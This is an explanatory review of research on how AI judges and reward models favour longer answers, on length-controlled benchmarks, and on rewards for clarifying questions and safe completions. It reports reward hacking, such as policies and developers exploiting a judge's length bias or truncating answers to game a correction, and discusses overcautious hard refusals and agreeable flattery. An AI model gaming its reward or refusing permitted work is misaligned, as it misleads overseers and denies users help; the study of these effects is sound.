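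*DeepRepoQA* (2026) had people and AI judges score the same answers to questions about computer code. The AI panel's scores were 4.85 points lower than the human panel's for answers of under 100 words, but only 1.16 points lower for answers of 100 to 300 words. Relative to the human panel, the AI panel therefore favored longer answers, but the effect was small. Length explained only about 3% of the variation in the gap between the panels, which agreed closely about which answers were good.

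A judge's small biases matter more once developers try to raise their scores. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares chatbots, did not control for length at first because human raters had shown similar biases. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) report in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that AI systems could then exploit the judge's biases in ways that would probably not have worked on people. They asked models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. Claude 2.1, told to be detailed, won 24.4% of its comparisons, while the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo, told to be concise, won 22.9%.

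### Comparing answers as if they were equally long

Dubois and colleagues corrected the benchmark by estimating what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been the same length. AlpacaEval gives 805 instructions to the model under test and to a baseline model, then asks the judge for the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. The correction begins by fitting this formula to the judge's preferences:

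P(tested model wins) = logistic(model term + φ × tanh(d / s) + instruction term)

Here d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choice. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), also appears in the Bradley-Terry formula. The model term measures the tested model's overall quality, and the instruction term adjusts for the difficulty of each instruction. The tanh function levels off as its input grows, so a few extra paragraphs matter less when an answer is already much longer than the other.

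The second step sets d to zero, which removes the length term, and averages the new predictions over all the instructions. For example, suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, but its answers are always one standard deviation longer and φ is 0.8. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the length term is 0.61 and the model wins about 65% of the time. Removing the length term gives 50%. If its answers were two standard deviations longer, the uncorrected win rate would rise only to about 68%.

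The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. The table shows each model's win rate under the concise, standard and detailed instructions.

| Model | Original win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9%, 50.0%, 64.3% | 41.9%, 50.0%, 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, 18.3%, 24.6% | 23.0%, 23.7%, 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%, 15.7%, 24.4% | 18.2%, 25.3%, 30.3% |

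The length-controlled ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although this improvement was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07). If the improvement is real, the AI judge probably gave length more weight than the website's users did. But those users may reward length too, so close agreement with them doesn't show that a benchmark is free of length bias.

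Developers could also exploit the correction by cutting most of a model's answers down to a few characters, so that the regression attributes its losses to shortness. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, the shortened answers won only 3.7% of the original comparisons, but their length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced the latter to 12.2%, which is still too high. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the estimate may also fail if a model's answers are always long or always short, because the regression then has little evidence of how length affects that model's results. More fundamentally, the correction can remove credit for useful detail along with credit for padding, since a model that wins by including more information will also tend to write more.

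Chatbot Arena applies a similar method, called style control, to human votes. It adds terms for length and for formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists, to the regression that turns votes into ratings. This estimates how models would rank if their answers had similar length and formatting. The method has the same limitation, because the regression has only one average effect for lists, while a numbered list may be decoration in one answer and the clearest way to give a recipe in another.

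These AlpacaEval figures are now mainly of historical interest. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, an entry in a software vendor's glossary, the official leaderboard last changed in December 2024 and has no frontier models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers in 2026 still adjust for length, but within their own studies. For example, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* compares answers to the same question, and *DeepRepoQA* uses a regression and also reports results separately for short and longer answers.

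### The effort of reading

All these adjustments measure length in words, tokens or characters, but a short answer can still be hard to read. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) looked for constructions that earlier research had linked to slow or difficult reading. These included rare combinations of words, grammatically related words placed far apart, strings of three or more nouns, and nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"). They also counted lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need living ones (an asymmetry "bites") and relative clauses without "that" ("the house the contractors built").

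The sample contained 120 chats, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays from 14 models in total. The human texts used for comparison were film and television subtitles, posts from a question-and-answer site, and 2,934 highly rated student essays. All nine frontier and near-frontier models used more rare word combinations than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need living ones. In conversation, most of them also used longer distances between grammatically linked words, more strings of nouns, and more relative clauses without "that".

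The researchers also translated each sentence into Japanese and back to see whether the same content could have taken a simpler form. Most of the difficult features became less common, especially in chats and coding sessions. But translation tends to replace unusual wording in any text, so the comparison with human writing is more convincing, though film dialogue is only a rough match for a conversation with a chatbot. Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer difficult features than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, so newer models aren't always worse.

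Clark and colleagues suspect that training for mathematics and coding encourages dense writing because it rewards correct answers without rewarding clarity. To test part of this idea, they used GRPO with a length penalty to train a small model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Without a KL penalty, the model learned to leave out optional words such as "that" almost every time, whereas people include or omit them depending on the context. It also left out "that" in constructions it had not practised, but showed little sign of doing so in less closely related ones. The experiment shows that a length penalty can change how a model builds sentences as well as how much it says, but not that the penalty caused the style of any commercial chatbot.

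This study inferred reading effort from features of the texts, without testing human readers. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) also had no human readers, and used predicted reading times to compare 496 human-written articles with versions rewritten by language models. The rewritten versions were shorter and were predicted to take slightly less time in total, but more time per word. The two studies suggest that word counts can underestimate the effort of reading a dense answer, and that cutting an answer by a third may not make it a third easier to read.

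A preference vote doesn't record how much effort it took to read an answer. A rater may struggle through an answer and still choose it for its content, or skim it and choose it because it looks thorough, and the reward model receives the same label in both cases. The thumbs-up and heart buttons in chatbots have the same limitation.

### Preference and later benefit

A carefully controlled rating study can show which answers people choose and roughly how much length contributes to the choice, but it normally ends before anyone acts on the answer. For example, a canteen cook who asks about cooling rice will find out days later whether the advice was adequate, and the rater who chose between the answers may never find out.

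*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) comes closer to measuring benefit by comparing preferences for clinical answers with separate safety scores. The preferred answers were systematically longer and tended to score lower on safety-critical qualities. This held for both short and long case descriptions. The safety scores are still assessments of text, so finding out which answers helped would require following the patients.

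## Experiments that reward collaboration and useful answers

A rater who compares two replies can't see how the conversation would have continued after each one. Some researchers therefore score a reply by what happens afterwards, such as whether the user ends up with a working program or the document they had in mind. A one-line question can then score higher than a page of text.

### Why rating single replies discourages questions

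Suppose someone asks, "How long does cooked rice keep?" Rice keeps far longer in a freezer than in a fridge, so a chatbot could sensibly ask where it will be stored. A rater comparing that question with a confident paragraph about fridges sees advice only in the paragraph. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that ratings based on such comparisons are why language models usually guess what an ambiguous request means.

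Their remedy is to have annotators answer the model's clarifying question and see its next reply before choosing. Several annotators, who may mean different things by the same request, judge each candidate. Suppose five people ask about storing rice, three with a fridge in mind and two with a freezer. A direct answer about fridges satisfies three of them. A clarifying question could satisfy all five, but only if the model then gives each person the right answer. If it satisfies only three, the direct answer is preferred, because ties go to the reply that saves the user a turn.

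Zhang and colleagues used simulated users in place of annotators in their experiments. They took search queries for which people had already marked one or more acceptable answers, and created one simulated user for each answer. They then used DPO to train three small models on the resulting preferences. For comparison, they trained the same models on rankings from a ready-made reward model, itself trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. The scores below are out of 100 and combine the share of a model's answers that were expected with the share of expected answers it gave.

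| Starting model | Before preference training | Trained on single-reply rankings | Trained on outcomes after the user's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

All of these models ask a question every time, so the comparison is between the questions they learned to ask. Using the single-reply reward model did not reliably improve results, with effects ranging from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.4. Looking one exchange ahead added at least 5 points for every model.

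Learning when to ask was harder. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer scored 24.3 and answered 44% of the queries directly. Its choices matched people's labels of which queries were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, while random choices at the same rate matched 52.1%. It did better at recognising clear questions that it could already answer correctly (61.9% against 55.4%). A model may be right to answer an ambiguous query directly if it couldn't use the user's reply, but a needless question still makes extra work for the user.

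### How CollabLLM scores a reply

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, applied the same idea to longer tasks. They score a reply by the average result of the conversations that might follow it, and call this the multiturn-aware reward:

reward for a reply = average of R(conversation so far + reply + continuation)

The training program estimates this average by sampling possible continuations of the conversation. After each candidate reply, the language model GPT-4o-mini plays the user and continues the conversation with the assistant. Wu and colleagues sampled three continuations for each reply and looked two turns ahead. The simulated user has a goal that the assistant can't see, such as an article the user would be happy with. Its instructions are to begin with vague requests, make occasional mistakes, and end the chat once it has met its goal.

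The score R for a conversation has three parts:

R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success measures how well the final result matches a reference, such as the correct solution to a maths problem. The second term is a penalty, capped at 1, for the amount of text the user has to read and write. An AI judge scores interactivity from 0 to 1.

λ determines how many extra tokens a gain in interactivity can offset. For document editing, λ was 0.0001, so a rise of 0.1 in interactivity offset 1,000 extra tokens. For coding and mathematics, λ was 0.0005, so the same rise offset 200 tokens, and the length penalty stopped growing at 2,000 tokens. The average mathematics conversation in the tests was longer than that, so adding text at the end of a full conversation would not have increased the penalty. This may have been less of a problem in training, because conversations were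 often scored before they reached their full length.

One coding example shows how the multiturn-aware reward differs from an ordinary rating. The simulated user wanted a function to split a text file into words. The untrained model wrote one immediately, with unrequested steps that converted the text to lower case and removed common words. CollabLLM first asked about the user's requirements. An AI judge of helpfulness preferred the immediate program because it looked more complete. Both replies scored zero on task success, because the untrained model's program was wrong and CollabLLM hadn't written one yet. The multiturn-aware reward was much higher for CollabLLM's questions, which led to a program that passed every test.

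### Results in simulated conversations

Wu and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on three tasks with simulated users. In the first, the assistant helped write a document, which was scored by its similarity (BLEU) to one of 100 published articles. The other two used 600 coding problems, scored by automatic tests, and 200 difficult competition mathematics problems. Baselines included the original model and the same model with a prompt telling it to ask clarifying questions and be concise. Each cell in the table gives the task score, the number of tokens the assistant wrote per conversation, and the interactivity score out of 100.

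| Model | Documents | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2; 2,490; 46 | 9.3; 1,590; 22 | 11.0; 3,400; 44 |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0; 2,180; 62 | 11.0; 1,510; 34 | 12.5; 2,900; 46 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.2; 2,210; 68 | 11.7; 1,350; 42 | 13.5; 2,880; 58 |
| PPO | 38.5; 2,000; 78 | 14.0; 1,350; 41 | 13.0; 2,590; 52 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4; 2,150; 82 | 12.3; 1,350; 47 | 15.5; 2,400; 50 |
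| Online DPO | 36.8; 2,000; 92 | 13.0; 1,310; 52 | 16.5; 2,370; 60 |

Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on the highest-scoring simulated conversations. Offline DPO used preference pairs prepared in advance, while online DPO kept generating new conversations during training. In the headline results, online DPO had 18.5% better task performance and 46.3% more interactivity than the best baseline, and used 13.3% fewer tokens.

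The gain in interactivity is the least informative of the three. Interactivity was part of the reward, so a rise mainly confirms that the training worked as intended. The judge's instructions reserve the top mark for an assistant that is very engaging and asks all the relevant questions, and a model could raise that score without being more useful. The average gain is also slightly too high because the baseline is the prompted model for documents and coding but the untrained model, which had the lower interactivity score, for mathematics. Using the prompted model throughout gives an average of about 44%.

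Task success was also part of the reward, but it was measured with reference articles, program tests and known solutions, so an engaging manner was less likely to raise the score. Task scores rose by 1.8 points for documents, 2 for coding and 4 for mathematics. These gains look larger as percentages (5%, 18% and 32%) because the starting scores were low. In mathematics, 4 points is eight more correct answers out of 200, a difference that could partly be chance. More interactivity didn't reliably bring better results. PPO had the highest task scores for documents and coding, although online DPO was clearly more interactive in both.

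The trained models used fewer tokens than the untrained one in all three tasks, while asking more questions and getting better results. Being more helpful didn't require more text in these tests, probably because a question at the start can save the user from reading a long draft with the wrong content.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether looking ahead was responsible for the improvement. On the document task, they compared rewards that looked one, two or three turns ahead with three that scored only the immediate reply: a judge's helpfulness score, task success alone, and task success combined with the token and interactivity terms. All the forward-looking rewards did better than the immediate ones on document quality, length and interactivity, and looking further ahead generally helped. They chose two turns to balance performance against the computation needed for simulation. The most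 useful comparison is with the combined immediate reward, because it has the same terms and differs only in not looking ahead.

CollabLLM's tendency to ask for clarification also carried over to a task it had not been trained on. After training on coding, it answered questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often users' questions are ambiguous and how much a needless question annoys them.

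*Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) tried the CollabLLM recipe on a newer and smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, using conversations built from 200 mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from 62.9% to 40.3%, probably because the model overfitted or forgot earlier skills. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 67.4%. Results from one small model are limited evidence, but they suggest that training a model to imitate collaborative conversations is riskier than using reinforcement learning to reward it for collaborating.

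### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with the help of CollabLLM, the untrained model or the prompted model, without knowing which. User satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM. People also spent 10.4% less time with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and 15.6% less than with the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions. Of CollabLLM's users, 56.9% rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of the untrained model's users.

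The study with workers is better evidence than the simulations, because the workers had no connection to the training reward. Their comments suggest why they were more satisfied with CollabLLM. One complained that the untrained model had "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while a CollabLLM user liked being asked about things they had never considered. But another CollabLLM user had to repeat information they had already given.

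However, the study's rules favoured an assistant that asks questions. Participants made notes on what they wanted to write and were told not to paste them all into the chat at once. An assistant that drew the notes out gradually therefore had an advantage it might not have with someone who states everything in the first message. Participants also had to complete at least eight exchanges, so they could not finish early after a good first draft, and the time saved may reflect shorter replies more than fewer exchanges. Participants judged their own documents, and nobody tested whether other readers liked the documents better.

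### Rewarding the questions themselves

CollabLLM rewards a question for its effect on the conversation. A simpler approach is to reward the question as soon as it produces useful information. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used writing tasks from 266 professionals in 25 fields, such as planning mathematics lessons for a primary school class. They showed the assistant the goal and the background facts, but hid the recommended procedure and the requirements for the finished document. The assistant could ask up to five questions of a simulated expert who had the hidden text. A question earned a reward of 1 if answering it required any sentence of the hidden text, and 0 otherwise.

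Huang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with this reward. GPT-4o then wrote the document from the conversation, and an AI judge checked it against the hidden requirements. When the trained model asked the questions, the documents met 65% of the requirements on average, compared with 50% for the untrained Qwen model and 51% for GPT-4o. Supervised fine-tuning on invented conversations made both models slightly worse. The benefit of the reward varied by field. In social science, the trained model scored 83% and the untrained one 65%, but in technology the trained model scored 53%, barely above OpenAI's o3-mini at 52%.

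Three annotators also compared 30 pairs of outputs from the trained model and o3-mini. They preferred the trained model's questions 62% of the time and o3-mini's 20%, with the rest tied. For outlines of the final document, the figures were 50% and 22%. The headline figures of 42% and 28% are the differences between these percentages. The annotators had instructions to favour questions that spark further thought over those that clarify surface details, so the result doesn't show that users would find the trained model's questions easier to answer.

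This reward doesn't account for the user's effort. Under the published formula, a question earns the point for drawing out a hidden sentence even if an earlier question had already revealed it. The five-question limit keeps the possible harm small. The reward also suits questions that only an expert could answer. For the lesson plan, the trained model asked how to create a flexible framework that adapts to students' engagement during class. The simulated expert had text that answered this, but a teacher seeking help might reasonably expect the chatbot to work it out.

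### Predicting the user's reply

An assistant's question takes up one of the user's turns, and sometimes the assistant could have worked out the answer itself. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to train an assistant to anticipate objections before it shows a draft. In psychology, "theory of mind" is the ability to infer what other people know and want. In this method, called CToM, it means predicting the user's next message.

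At each turn the assistant makes a short plan and chooses one of three actions:

- Ask sends the user a clarifying question.
- Draft begins a hidden loop. The assistant writes a draft, predicts the user's reply to it, and revises the draft if the predicted reply sounds dissatisfied. After at most three revisions, it shows the user the result.
- Commit submits the last draft that the user saw and ends the conversation.

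A fixed list of phrases, such as "wrong" and "could you", determines whether a predicted reply sounds dissatisfied. During training, the simulated user replies to every draft, including those that the assistant discarded, and the assistant learns to make its predictions more like those replies. GRPO trains the assistant's behaviour at the same time. Its reward is the task score, between 0 and 1, minus 0.01 times this measure of effort:

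effort = 0.5 × (user turns / maximum turns) + 0.1 × min(1, user tokens / limit) + 0.4 × min(1, assistant tokens / limit)

A mathematics conversation that uses half of each limit (two of four turns, 166 of 332 user tokens, and 512 of 1,024 visible assistant tokens) has an effort of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.005. The maximum penalty is 0.01, a hundredth of the value of a correct answer. The penalty can still influence training, because effort alone determines the advantages when GRPO compares four conversations that all solved the problem or all failed.

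Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a larger Qwen model acting as the user. They tested it on competition mathematics, coding problems and the same kind of document task as CollabLLM. The table gives the task score out of 100 and the number of assistant tokens the user saw.

| Method | Mathematics | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.1; 1,104 | 34.0; 235 | 13.7; 259 |
| Plain GRPO | 74.1; 2,255 | 48.9; 253 | 17.9; 353 |
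| CToM | 79.6; 541 | 51.1; 460 | 19.1; 960 |
| CToM without the effort penalty | 82.2; 871 | 54.4; 527 | 19.2; 1,396 |
| CToM without training on predictions | 77.8; 290 | 47.0; 571 | 18.0; 1,198 |

CToM's advantage over plain GRPO is clearest in mathematics, where accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.6% and the user saw about a quarter as much text. Plain GRPO doubled the amount of visible text in mathematics, even though it had the same reward, including the effort penalty. Part of CToM's reduction in visible text comes from moving work into hidden drafts and predictions, which don't count as effort. The user doesn't have to read them, but they still take computing time. In coding, the 2-point gain over plain GRPO is smaller than the standard error of either score (about 3 points), so it could easily be due to chance.

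In coding and writing, CToM showed users more text than plain GRPO did. Plain GRPO usually stopped after its first program or document and never used the user's feedback, so its short conversations were not efficient collaboration. When the first program in a coding conversation failed a test, plain GRPO's average score stayed at 30.0, while CToM's reached 46.2 by the end.

Removing the effort penalty from CToM's training raised scores by 2.5 points in mathematics and 3.4 in coding, although the coding difference is again close to the standard error. It also increased the visible text by 15% to 61% across the three tasks. Training on predictions improved scores and reduced the number of replies users had to write, by 8% in coding and 17% in writing. This may be the more useful finding, since it suggests that an assistant can reduce the user's work by understanding the task better as well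 as by saying less.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the assistant should ask more questions. After ordinary training, questions made up none of its actions in mathematics, 3% in coding and 33% in writing. This fits the tasks, since a mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, whereas a short request for an article leaves most of the content open. They then added a bonus for keeping the choice of action more random. Questions rose to 22%, 21% and 46% of actions, and the scores fell in all three areas:

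| Task | Ordinary training | With more questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 79.6 | 72.6 |
| Coding | 51.1 | 48.9 |
| Writing | 19.1 | 18.8 |

The fall in mathematics is large, but the falls in the other two areas are smaller than their standard errors. A version trained only on the task score also did worse in all three areas when it asked more questions. However, the bonus rewarded randomness, so the extra questions may have been poor. The experiment is a good reason not to judge an assistant by how often it asks questions, but it doesn't rule out rewarding useful ones.

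### Refusals that still help

A reward that treats refusal as the safe choice can also discourage useful answers. Earlier safety training at OpenAI taught models either to comply fully with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah, et al., 2025) shows that this decision can depend on how the request is worded. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical instructions for igniting a firework compound from a distance when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the user began with "Tell me how" and asked for the same information.

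Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the content of the answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A serious violation of the safety policy scores 0 for safety, and a borderline one scores between 0 and 1. An answer can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. Suppose a curt refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, while general guidance with no dangerous detail scores 1 and 0.6. The rewards are 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the guidance. Full instructions that score 0 for safety get no reward, however helpful they are. If the reward were the sum of the two scores, a dangerous answer that scored 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness would get the same reward as a safe answer that scored 1 and 0.

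Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. They compared o3 with GPT-5, and also trained two models that differed only in their safety training. The second comparison isolates the effect better, since GPT-5 was also more capable in many other ways. There, the new training made answers safer when a request could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose, and kept safety about the same for clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests. Across their experiments, the remaining violations were less severe and the models were more helpful. The helpfulness scores cover only answers that passed the safety check, so the two models' averages may come from slightly different sets of prompts.

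Rewarding indirect helpfulness could bring back some elaboration. GPT-5 declined to give the technical details in the firework request, then listed relevant standards, recommended the manufacturer's data and certified equipment, and offered to draft a checklist. Its answer was far longer than o3's one-sentence refusal. A licensed professional might find it useful, but someone who wanted only the missing numbers would have more to read and still not get them. If the helpfulness score already favours long answers, multiplying it by the safety score does not correct that bias.

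### Rewarding good replies or penalising bad ones

Safe-completions training rewards useful answers and penalises unsafe ones. A designer who wants better clarifying questions can similarly reward good questions or penalise bad guesses. Machine-learning researchers sometimes call the penalty negative reinforcement, but in Skinner's terminology it is punishment.

Suppose a model responds to ambiguous requests by guessing 90% of the time, asking a useful question 6% of the time and asking a pointless one 4% of the time. Penalising guesses doesn't favour useful questions over pointless ones, because the ratio between them stays the same under the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty. If the penalty on guessing reduces guesses to 50%, useful questions rise to 30% and pointless ones to 20%. If rewarding useful questions instead raises them to 50%, guesses fall to about 48% and pointless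 questions to about 2%.

In this ideal case, penalising guesses by 1 has the same effect as rewarding every other reply by 1, because adding the same amount to the reward for every reply to a prompt changes nothing. In practice the choice can matter, because the model learns only from the replies sampled during training. The model in the example produces a guess to penalise in nine samples out of ten, but a useful question to reward only about once in seventeen. Penalties may therefore change behaviour sooner, while rewards give clearer guidance once the good behaviour is common enough to sample.

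Experiments that separate the two effects, such as those in *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models*, have used problems with checkable answers. A program can identify wrong answers in mathematics, but a guess at what a user means may be right for one person and wrong for another. Results from mathematics therefore can't show which approach would make a chatbot more helpful in conversation.

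### What simulated users leave out

Apart from the 201-person study, most of the evidence on multi-turn rewards comes from language models playing the user. Researchers can run thousands of conversations cheaply this way and compare different replies to the same request, which nobody can do with a real person. But simulated users differ from real ones in ways that could make asking questions look more useful than it is.

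Simulated users often have information that real users lack. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the simulated user had access to the expected answer when it replied to a clarifying question. The program discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply could still give a hint. Asking questions improved scores even for queries with only one meaning, from 25.4 for Llama 2 when it answered directly to 38.3 with the best training. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that questions help a model find the right answer more generally. Hints could also explain the improvement, and a real user who doesn't know the answer couldn't give them.

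CToM has a similar problem in mathematics. Its simulated user can tell whether a solution is right, which a student who needs help usually can't do. The conversation also counts as a success if any of up to four turns contains the correct answer, so the 79.6% is not comparable with accuracy on a first attempt.

Simulated users are also more patient than real ones, who may ignore a question, repeat the request or close the window instead of answering. The token and turn penalties are meant to represent impatience, but designers choose their size without measuring how much an extra question burdens a real person. CollabLLM's simulator is also prompted to begin with a vague request, so the training conversations may need more clarification than ordinary ones. Its goal document stays fixed, while a person writing an article may change their mind after seeing a draft.

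A model can be good at solving tasks but bad at playing the user. Shekkizhar and colleagues had 11 models answer a question and then write the user's next message. When they took the most likely output, the largest Qwen3.5 model answered 96.8% of the GSM8K problems correctly but wrote a plausible user reply only 0.8% of the time. The Qwen3.5 models usually repeated the original question. More random sampling raised the share of plausible replies, to as much as 22% for one model. The models had no instructions to act as users, so a carefully prompted simulator could do much better. Still, the result is a reason to check a simulator against real conversations before training on its replies.

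An assistant may also learn the habits of one simulator. CToM's predictions became much closer to the simulated user's replies in both wording and meaning, but the same model played the user in training and testing. Zeng and colleagues call a study with real users the most important next step. It could show whether the assistant still predicts objections correctly when people phrase them differently, and whether people prefer to work with it. Rewards from real users remove the need for a simulator, but they bring back the preference for pleasing answers that these experiments were partly designed to avoid.

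## Experiments that trace longer answers to the reward

CollabLLM's reward included a penalty for length, and its answers became shorter and more useful. Ordinary RLHF has no such penalty, and its answers usually become longer. Singhal and colleagues asked how much of the apparent improvement from RLHF is added length, using three sets of preference data:

- WebGPT has 19,600 examples of long answers to general questions, with people's choices between them.
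- Stack has pairs of answers to technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites, where the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. The researchers used 100,000 pairs.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, with instructions that steered one towards being helpful and the other towards being unhelpful.

For each dataset they used RLHF with PPO to train a Llama model with 7 billion parameters that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

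### Comparing answers of the same length

Singhal and colleagues grouped answers from before and after PPO by length, in 20-token intervals, and compared the average rewards within each group. Rewards should rise within the groups if training improves answers in ways unrelated to length. If training only makes answers longer, more of them will fall into groups that already had higher rewards.

Suppose short answers score 0, long ones score 1, and the starting model writes long answers 20% of the time, so its average reward is 0.2. After training, both kinds score 0.1 more and 80% of answers are long, so the average is 0.9. Only 0.1 of the 0.7 increase, or 14%, comes from higher scores at the same length.

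The table gives the results of this calculation for the real models.

| Dataset | Average tokens, before and after | Total gain in reward | Gain at the same length | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 and 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| RLCD | 59 and 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Stack | 203 and 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |

Stack's higher share may be partly due to a length limit. Its answers were already close to the limit before PPO, so the policy had little room to gain reward by writing more.

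The 2% for WebGPT is imprecise because few answers from before training were as long as those from after it, so there were few of similar length to compare. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%. Most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD still came with extra length, but this doesn't show that the extra text was padding.

### A reward for nothing but length

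Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The reward is 1 for an answer of exactly the target length and falls as the answer gets shorter or longer than that. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, an answer of 100 tokens earns 0.64 and one of 230 tokens earns 0.53, so the formula doesn't reward unlimited length. The targets for RLCD and Stack were 120 and 250. (On WebGPT the target was also the maximum length in training, so there the reward simply rose with length up to the limit.)

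The researchers compared the trained models with the starting model using AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models. For each method, the table gives the share of 500 comparisons it won against the starting model and the average number of tokens in its answers.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 58%; 230 | 58%; 257 | 63%; 94 |
| PPO with the length formula | 56%; 118 | 59%; 252 | 64%; 98 |
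| Length formula, no KL penalty | 53%; 167 | 58%; 248 | 51%; 163 |
| Longest of eight answers, no PPO | 48%; 141 | 57%; 249 | 52%; 117 |

The formula doesn't depend on the question or on whether the answer is correct, yet it did about as well as the learned reward models. A win rate of 58% or 63% is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned what makes an answer helpful.

The judges' own preference for long answers doesn't fully explain this result. On WebGPT and RLCD, choosing the longest of eight answers produced longer text than training with the formula, but won only about half the comparisons. Removing the KL penalty also made answers longer and less successful. Singhal and colleagues suggest, without testing it directly, that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, which the starting model would rarely write, so the policy has to reach the target length by being more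 descriptive. If so, some of the added length was useful even though the reward didn't depend on usefulness.

### Looking for the cause in the training

To find out which part of RLHF makes answers longer, Singhal and colleagues changed one part at a time. They tried four changes to PPO:

- They rescaled the rewards by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation.
- They tripled the strength of the KL penalty, from 0.04 to 0.12.
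- They left answers above a certain length out of the training updates.
- They added a length penalty, (1 − length / N) × σ, where σ is the typical spread of the rewards. An answer twice as long as N lost one σ.

They also tried three changes to the reward model's training data. The first was to discard comparisons until longer answers won and lost equally often at each difference in length. The second was to add pairs in which an answer to the right question beats an answer to a different question. The third was to keep only the comparisons on which an earlier reward model had low confidence, which were about half of the total.

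The table gives the average number of tokens and the win rate against ordinary PPO. "Failed" means the reward did not rise during training.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PPO) | 230; 50% | 257; 50% | 94; 50% |
| Starting model, no PPO | 100; 42% | 203; 42% | 59; 37% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128; 49% | 249; 46% | 82; 41% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120; 45% | 250; 45% | 97; 43% |
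| Long answers left out | 127; 48% | Failed | Failed |
| Length penalty | Failed | Failed | 72; 44% |
| Balanced lengths in the data | No result | 148; 57% | 82; 44% |
| Answers to other questions added | 139; 49% | 256; 58% | 112; 44% |
| Low-confidence comparisons only | 141; 44% | 244; 44% | 97; 50% |

On WebGPT, some of the extra length made little difference to the judges. Rescaling the rewards cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges still preferred the rescaled model's answers 49% of the time. On the other two datasets, the judges found the answers significantly worse with every change to PPO that worked at all. None of these changes kept answers as short as the starting model's, and most of the gain in reward still came with added length.

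The changes to the data had stronger effects. On Stack, balancing the lengths made answers shorter than the starting model's, and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers. The same change made answers worse on RLCD, so it isn't a reliable remedy. But the Stack result shows that PPO can improve answers while shortening them if the reward model allows it.

### Why the reward models followed length

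This is one reason Singhal and colleagues blame the reward model more than PPO. Another is that the rewards correlated with length much more strongly than the preferences did. Always choosing the longer answer would match the recorded preference only 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Yet among eight answers to the same question, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively.

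Balancing the data removed this correlation on WebGPT and Stack, but the WebGPT reward model's accuracy in predicting preferences fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to guessing. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62 even after balancing. Adding answers from other questions to the data reduced the correlation on all three datasets with no loss of accuracy, but on Stack and RLCD the policy's answers were no shorter.

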